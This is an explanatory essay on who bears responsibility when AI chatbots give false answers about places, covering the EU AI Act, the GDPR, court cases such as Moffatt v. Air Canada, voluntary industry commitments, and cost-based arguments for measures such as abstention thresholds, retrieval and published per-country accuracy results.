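The EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring AI to be accurate about places, but its accuracy rules cover only "high-risk" systems. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, lists employment, education, migration and access to essential services among the high-risk fields. The rules mainly bind the "provider", which the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* defines as whoever develops a system, or has it developed, and puts it on the EU market under its own name. A company that builds a product on another firm's model and sells it in the EU under its own brand is therefore also a provider, even if it is based elsewhere.

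The amended text in the European Commission's *Article 10* requires the data used to train and test a high-risk system to be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and error-free as possible for the system's purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical setting where the provider intends the system to be used, as far as that purpose requires.

That last rule concerns the place where a system operates, which may differ from the place it gives answers about. Systems that help authorities examine asylum claims are high-risk. Suppose German officials use one to check an applicant's account of life in Monywa, Myanmar. Read literally, the geographical rule requires data suited to Germany, because the system operates there. A lawyer seeking better data on Myanmar would do better to rely on the general rule that data must be relevant and complete for the purpose.

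The European Commission's *Article 13* requires a provider's instructions to deployers to state the system's accuracy and any known circumstances that may affect it. A provider that knew its asylum tool was often wrong about Myanmar would have to tell deployers. The instructions must also give the system's performance for specific groups of people, but only "when appropriate". Neither rule requires the provider to give asylum applicants these figures.

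High-risk systems must also reach an "appropriate level of accuracy" under the European Commission's *Article 15*, which gives no number. The Commission's *Recital 74* says the level depends on the system's purpose and on the "generally acknowledged state of the art". Judging systems by the state of the art could excuse an accuracy gap that all leading models share, such as the one between Nigeria and Britain. But the reference to purpose counts against excusing it, because an asylum tool that is often wrong about applicants' home countries does its job badly even if its competitors are no better.

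None of these rules applies yet. They were due to take effect in August 2026, but the EU amended the Act in July. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI inside regulated products such as machinery.

General-purpose models, which power the main chatbots, have had their own rules since August 2025. Developers must document these models and explain their capabilities and limitations to companies that build on them, but the models don't have to meet any standard of factual accuracy. A general assistant that gives the wrong opening year for Monywa's hospital therefore doesn't breach the Act's accuracy rules today, and won't in 2028 either, because answering general questions is not a high-risk use.

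### False statements about people

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already requires personal data to be accurate, and this rule applies to chatbots. Companies must take "every reasonable step" to correct or erase inaccurate data.

The campaign group noyb used this rule in a complaint to Austria's data protection authority in April 2024, after ChatGPT repeatedly gave a wrong date of birth for a public figure. According to noyb, OpenAI replied that it could not correct the date, and could block it only by blocking all other information about the person. In March 2025 noyb complained in Norway on behalf of a man whom ChatGPT had falsely described as the murderer of two of his children. The same answer included his real home town and the correct number of children.

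In May 2024 a task force of European data protection authorities concluded that warning users that chatbots make mistakes is helpful but does not by itself satisfy the GDPR's accuracy rule.

The GDPR protects only information about identifiable people, so it gives a country no right to accurate statements about itself. For example, a false statement that a named doctor in an EU country has lost a medical licence could breach the GDPR, but a false opening year for a hospital could not.

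### Negligence and misleading claims

Courts and regulators have also applied older laws to wrong chatbot answers. In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline's website chatbot had told Jake Moffatt, who was booking travel after a grandmother's death, that passengers could claim a bereavement discount up to 90 days after buying a ticket. The airline's policy did not allow claims after the trip. Air Canada suggested that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this and ordered the airline to pay about C$812, including interest and fees.

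Moffatt had to show that the airline owed a duty of care, that it had not taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that relying on the answer was reasonable and led to a loss. This was fairly easy because the airline was answering its own customer about its own fares. Proving the same points is much harder when a general assistant answers a stranger's question about a hospital in another country.

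The outcome was different in *Walters v. OpenAI*, a defamation case that a court in the US state of Georgia decided in May 2025. ChatGPT had falsely told a journalist that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The court ruled for OpenAI. It cited the warnings the journalist had seen and OpenAI's efforts to reduce errors, and found that Walters had not shown negligence. Walters had also suffered no loss, because the journalist soon learned that the story was false and never published it.

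Consumer protection law covers what a company claims about its product. In September 2024 the attorney general of Texas settled with Pieces Technologies, which sold hospitals an AI tool that summarised patients' records. The company had advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one in 100,000, which the attorney general considered probably inaccurate. Pieces denied wrongdoing but agreed to explain how it defined and calculated such figures. A developer could face a similar case if it advertised equal accuracy in every country, but probably not if it published only an average and made no claim about particular countries.

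Publishers of reference works have long escaped liability for many factual errors. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), an American appeals court held that the publisher of a mushroom encyclopedia had no duty to check the book's facts. Two people who relied on the book had eaten poisonous mushrooms and needed liver transplants. In 2021 the EU's highest court ruled similarly under product liability law, holding that wrong advice did not make an Austrian newspaper a defective product. The newspaper had advised readers to leave grated horseradish on the skin for two to five hours instead of minutes.

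A new EU directive treats software as a product but still excludes information as such. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. Courts will have to decide whether a chatbot's answer is part of the software or information. Even if they decide it is part of the software, the directive covers injury and property damage but not purely financial losses, such as a tenant's lost deposit.

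Suppose a general assistant tells a traveller that a night clinic in Monywa is open, but the clinic closed years ago. If the company behind the assistant has made no special claim about Myanmar, it has not breached the AI Act's accuracy rules or the GDPR, and it has probably not misled consumers about its product. A traveller who suffered a serious injury might sue for negligence, but the company would point to its warnings and to competitors that make the same mistakes. If the traveller lost only an hour, a lawsuit would cost far more than the traveller could recover.

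### What companies have promised

Voluntary promises cover general assistants. The most relevant are the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments, which India's government announced at the AI Impact Summit on 19 February 2026. *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026) counts thirteen signatories. The Asia Group's *The Big Picture* (2026) names eleven: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, and the Indian developers BharatGen, Gnani AI, Sarvam AI and Soket.

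One of the two New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments is about publishing data on how people use AI. Under the other, "Strengthening Multilingual and Contextual Evaluations", companies will work with governments and local groups on datasets, benchmarks and expertise for testing AI in underrepresented languages and cultural contexts, according to IANS's *India unveils New Delhi Frontier AI Commitments to include Global South* (2026). The companies keep "flexibility in the choice of tools and evaluation methodologies".

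This wording specifies no number of languages or countries and no level of accuracy. The only deadline The Asia Group mentions is for the usage data, which is due by the next summit in 2027. A company could keep the promise by testing its model on a school exam translated into Yoruba, which would show almost nothing about how accurately the model answers questions about Nigeria.

The word "contextual" could cover more than that. Bhatia, Wisniak and colleagues use tuberculosis to explain the difference in *A Multilingual Paradigm for AI Created by All, for All* (2026). The disease is common in India and much rarer in most Western countries, so a health test translated from English may contain none of the questions about it that Indian patients ask. Bhatia and colleagues welcome the commitment but point out that it is not binding, and they call for companies to publish their results and for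 independent researchers to test the models.

The Asia Group expects companies to report their progress through existing channels such as the Hiroshima AI Process, a G7 scheme in which developers describe their own practices. Brookings found that the scheme's format makes reports hard to compare, and recommended stronger checks on their contents. A report in that format could show that a company had run some tests, but not whether its models did better than competitors' models on questions about Nigeria.

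Some signatories have done work of the kind they promised. Anthropic is developing tests of agricultural and legal tasks in India with Karya, an Indian data organisation, and the Collective Intelligence Project. This work was under way before the commitments, as Anthropic had announced it three days earlier, on the summit's opening day. Seven months later, the table of contents in its system card for Claude Fable 5.1 listed MILU, a test that draws on Indian exams, but still had no heading for results by country.

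*India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called the existence of any commitments "a good sign" and hoped they would lead to binding international agreements. A public promise can already have some legal force because American regulators may treat breaking it as a deceptive practice, but commitments this vague are hard to break.

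The latest pledge is even vaguer. In December 2026 Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Nvidia and OpenAI were among the signatories of the Dumfries House Principles, which followed a meeting with King Charles III. LaCasse reports in *UK secures latest AI safety pledges from major frontier model developers* that the principles include building models that are "safe, honest and transparent by design", and that it is unclear whether they bind anyone. An assistant that confidently gives an invented date is hardly honest, but the principle is too general for anyone to test for that.

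### Who can prevent the harm most cheaply

Unless law or promises shift the losses, they stay with the people who believed the false answers. In *The Costs of Accidents* (1970), the legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued that accident law should aim to minimise the combined cost of accidents and preventing them. He concluded that a loss should fall on the "cheapest cost avoider", the party that can prevent it at the lowest cost. That party then has a reason to prevent the loss whenever prevention costs less than paying for it.

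Suppose, with invented numbers, that people ask chatbots 10 million questions a year about one country and believe false answers to 12% of them. If each of these 1.2 million errors costs 50 cents on average, the loss is $600,000 a year. Suppose also that each of the following measures would halve that loss, saving $300,000 a year.

| Who acts | Measure | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Trains the model to abstain more often when unsure | $100,000 |
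| Health ministry | Publishes and updates a register of hospitals and clinics | $200,000 |
| 100 deployers | Each test and correct their own product, at $5,000 | $500,000 |
| Users | Spend a minute checking every answer, at $3 an hour | $500,000 |

With these numbers, the developer is the cheapest cost avoider. One change to the model reaches every deployer and user, while deployers working separately repeat one another's fixes. Checking by users is the least efficient option, because they can't tell which answers are false and have to check the true ones too. The developer also decides what to reward in training and when to release the model. Fixing errors before release is especially important for an open model, because the developer can't change copies people have already downloaded.

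A good objection is that developers don't know what people will do with an answer. The same date could settle a pub quiz question or an insurance claim, and a model that abstains often enough to be reliable for insurance claims will frustrate people using it for a quiz. The developer's cost should therefore include the value of the correct answers that users lose when the model abstains. If that value exceeds $100,000 in this example, the ministry becomes the cheapest cost avoider.

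This objection limits how cautious a developer should make a model for everyone. But the developer still has a duty to measure accuracy by country and tell deployers where it is low, whatever people use the answers for.

Deployers do know the setting. A company that sells tenancy advice in Sydney knows which act applies, can give the model the current text and can ask a lawyer to check typical answers. If a few such products account for most of the harm, fewer deployers need to do this, and their total cost falls. With ten deployers in the example instead of 100, it would be $50,000, half the developer's cost. The *Moffatt* decision fits this reasoning, since nobody was better placed than Air Canada to check statements about its fares.

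A deployer may be a clinic in Ghana with no budget for testing. If it must correct whatever the model gets wrong about Ghana, it has to make up for a defect that a similar clinic in Britain largely avoids, and it can't inspect the training data to find out what is missing. The duty to test should therefore grow with the deployer's resources and with the harm a wrong answer could do. Many people use a developer's own chatbot, such as ChatGPT, and there the developer is also the deployer and has both sets of duties.

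For some errors, only public bodies can help. Developers and deployers cannot look up a clinic's opening hours if nobody has published them. Once a ministry publishes a register, it is available to every model and search engine, and to people who never use AI.

But the countries with the thinnest coverage often have the poorest governments, and it seems unfair to ask them to pay so that foreign companies can sell a better product. Some governments also publish falsehoods, which makes official sources in those countries a poor remedy. The first problem can be solved, because a government can publish data that someone else pays for. At the New Delhi summit, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a $3 billion global fund on AI, according to The Asia Group. Such a fund, or developers themselves, could pay for registers in poor countries.

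The case for leaving the loss with users is that they know what is at stake for them. Someone about to drive a sick child to a clinic can phone first to check the answer, which would be unnecessary for a pub quiz. Developers and deployers can also warn users at almost no expense, and the court in *Walters* gave weight to such a warning.

The usual warning that a chatbot can make mistakes appears beside every answer, so users cannot tell from it that answers about Monywa are riskier than answers about Toronto. It also helps only users who have somewhere to check, and it does nothing for third parties, such as the owner of a hotel that a chatbot wrongly describes as closed. A specific warning, for example that the model often gets facts about Myanmar wrong, would justify leaving more of the loss with users, but a company can write one only if it has measured the model's accuracy about Myanmar.

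Developers should be the first to pay for measuring how reliability varies across places, making a model's stated confidence match its accuracy, and disclosing the results. Deployers that choose to use a model in a high-stakes setting should pay to check it there.

Calabresi's test also has a troubling implication for the smallest places. If people asked only 100,000 questions a year about a country, the loss in the example would be $6,000, so a measure that cost $100,000 for that country alone would not be worthwhile. Training a model to abstain when unsure would still be worthwhile because it works for all countries at once, but collecting facts about Tuvalu would not be. Anyone who thinks people in Tuvalu still deserve better answers needs an argument based on fairness as well as cost.

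### Equal accuracy and the danger of levelling down

If a simple fairness rule required a model to be equally accurate about every country, a company could comply by making some answers worse. Philosophers call this levelling down. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) argues that many methods for making AI systems fair equalise performance by lowering it for the better-served group, sometimes with no gain for anyone else. In cancer screening, for example, a system could equalise detection rates by missing more cancers in the group it had served well.

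An AI company could also comply by withdrawing its product from countries it serves badly. OpenAI blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks in 2023 after the country's data protection authority objected to its handling of personal data, including inaccurate statements about people. In 2024 Google restricted its Gemini chatbot's answers about elections worldwide as a precaution, so users in both well-documented and thinly documented countries got less information.

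Mittelstadt and colleagues instead propose minimum standards, which require a system to perform acceptably for every group, so that companies comply by improving the worst results. Another option is to give priority to the people who are served worst. The philosopher Derek Parfit set out this view in *Equality or Priority?* (1995). On this view, a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, and equality has no value in itself, so making Toronto's answers worse would achieve nothing.

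The next table compares the standards using invented accuracies for two cities. The minimum is 70% for each city. The priority score adds the two accuracies but counts the first 70 points of each twice, so 90% counts as 160 and 60% as 120.

| Option | Toronto | Monywa | Average | Gap | Meets the minimum | Priority score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 90% | 60% | 75% | 30 | No | 280 |
| Make Toronto worse | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 | No | 240 |
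| Improve what is easiest | 98% | 63% | 80.5% | 35 | No | 294 |
| Concentrate on Monywa | 90% | 70% | 80% | 20 | Yes | 300 |

A developer following a strict rule of equality would choose the second option, which helps nobody. One who wanted the best average would choose the third, which widens the gap. The minimum standard and the priority score both favour the last option. But if the developer could raise Monywa only to 69%, the priority score would still rise from 280 to 298, while Monywa would remain below the minimum, so a developer who cared only about compliance might not make the improvement. The minimum also gives developers no reason to go beyond 70%.

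The two standards suit different measures. A minimum works best for the share of attempted answers that are true, because a company can always meet it by having the model decline more questions. A sensible rule might allow at most one false answer in ten for any country, with a stricter limit for medical and legal questions. The limit should be looser where chatbots replace even worse sources, as they may for some teachers in Sierra Leone.

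A model that declined every question about Monywa would also satisfy this rule, so a minimum alone permits levelling down. Developers should therefore apply priority to the number of right answers, spending more of their effort on the countries that now get the fewest. Regulators could enforce the minimum with tests. Priority would be harder to enforce because it concerns how a company divides its budget, but regulators could require the company to publish the share of questions its model answers correctly for each country and to explain any fall.

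### What each measure would cost and repair

How much a measure to reduce errors would help depends on why a model gets facts about a place wrong. In an invented example, people ask a model 100 questions about Monywa. The model recalls 30 of the answers. It has stored another 15 but can't recall them, 20 more are on the web but not in the model, and nobody has published the remaining 35. If the model guesses whenever it can't recall an answer, and every guess is wrong, it gives 70 false answers.

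| Measure | Who pays | Cost | Most it could do for the 100 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Published results by country | Developer | Low | Nothing directly |
| Local testing before launch | Deployer | Moderate, for each product and place | Nothing directly |
| Abstention threshold | Developer | Low, plus some lost right answers | Prevent 70 false answers |
| Mandatory retrieval | Deployer | A small charge for every question | Add 35 right answers |
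| Correction channel | Developer and deployer | Depends on the number of reports | Correct errors one at a time |
| Paid local data | Developer or public fund | High, and recurring | Add the other 35 right answers |

Publishing results by country is cheaper than it may seem. A developer would need 77,200 questions to cover 400 facts for each of 193 countries. If each fact took an assumed 15 minutes to find and check, the work would take 19,300 hours and cost $386,000 at $20 an hour. Running the questions three times would add only about $70 at the Sierra Leonean chatbot's price of 30 cents per thousand answers, though leading models cost more. Several developers could split the cost by sharing the questions. These could be kept in a shared repository of tools for testing AI in the Global South, a proposal from the New Delhi summit that Singh and colleagues describe.

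Publishing models' accuracy by place makes the other measures easier to choose and enforce, though it doesn't correct any answers itself. A hospital in Ghana could compare how accurately models answer questions about Ghana, and a regulator could check whether a model meets a minimum standard. The main risk is that developers would train their models on the published questions and improve only on those. An independent body should therefore write the questions, keep most of them secret and replace them regularly.

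Local testing finds problems that a general test misses, because the testers know what local people ask. Karya collected more than 20,000 real queries for its evaluation of AI models with Indian communities. Bhatia and colleagues describe how community health workers helped create such tests and showed developers which terms people use and how long they want answers to be. Few deployers could afford a test that large, but a tenancy service in Sydney could have a lawyer check 100 answers. If half were wrong, that would be enough to show that the service shouldn't launch.

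An abstention threshold, the confidence level below which a model declines to answer, is the easiest way to stop false answers, and it works even where nobody has published the facts. It doesn't add correct answers, and it blocks some, because a model is sometimes right when it is unsure. A developer could set a cautious threshold by default and let deployers change it, because a quiz app and a clinic need different ones. The threshold also has to be tested on thinly covered places, where a model's confidence may be less accurate.

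Mandatory retrieval makes most sense for questions about law, medicine and voting, where a wrong answer can do serious harm and an authoritative page often exists. The New South Wales tenancy act is free online, so a tenancy service has no good reason to let a model answer from memory. In the Monywa example, retrieval could add up to 35 right answers: the 20 that are only on the web and the 15 that the model has stored but can't recall. It would find nothing for the remaining 35 questions, so the rule should also require the model to abstain when the search fails. Otherwise the model may guess or repeat errors from a bad page.

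A correction channel would let a hotel owner in Monywa report that the hotel is still open. The company could then add the correction to a list that the chatbot checks before it answers, which avoids the difficulty of changing a single fact inside a trained model. Somebody would have to verify each report, because competitors and propagandists would file false ones. The channel is also likely to help least where coverage is thinnest, since the people affected may never see the error and few others know enough to report it. Companies could reduce this problem by inviting local offices and newspapers to check what a chatbot says about their area.

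Only new data can supply the 35 answers that nobody has published. Singh and colleagues introduce an essay that makes a similar argument about language, calling for investment in the people who produce and digitise text because good datasets depend on them. For data about places, that could mean paying a health ministry to keep a register of clinics, or a local newspaper to open its archive. The register would be a recurring cost because clinics move and close.

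A developer that pays for such data may want to keep it private, which would improve only that company's answers. Public money should therefore require that the data be free for anyone to use. The data should also be published on the open web, not only added to training sets, because a model may fail to recall a fact that appears only once in its training data, while a search engine can find it on a single good page.

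A company that can't afford every measure should start with the abstention threshold and the published results, which cost little and cover all countries at once. It should then add retrieval for high-stakes questions. After that, it can pay for data, starting with the facts whose absence does the most harm. For example, the opening hours of Monywa's emergency clinic should come before the year the city's hospital opened.
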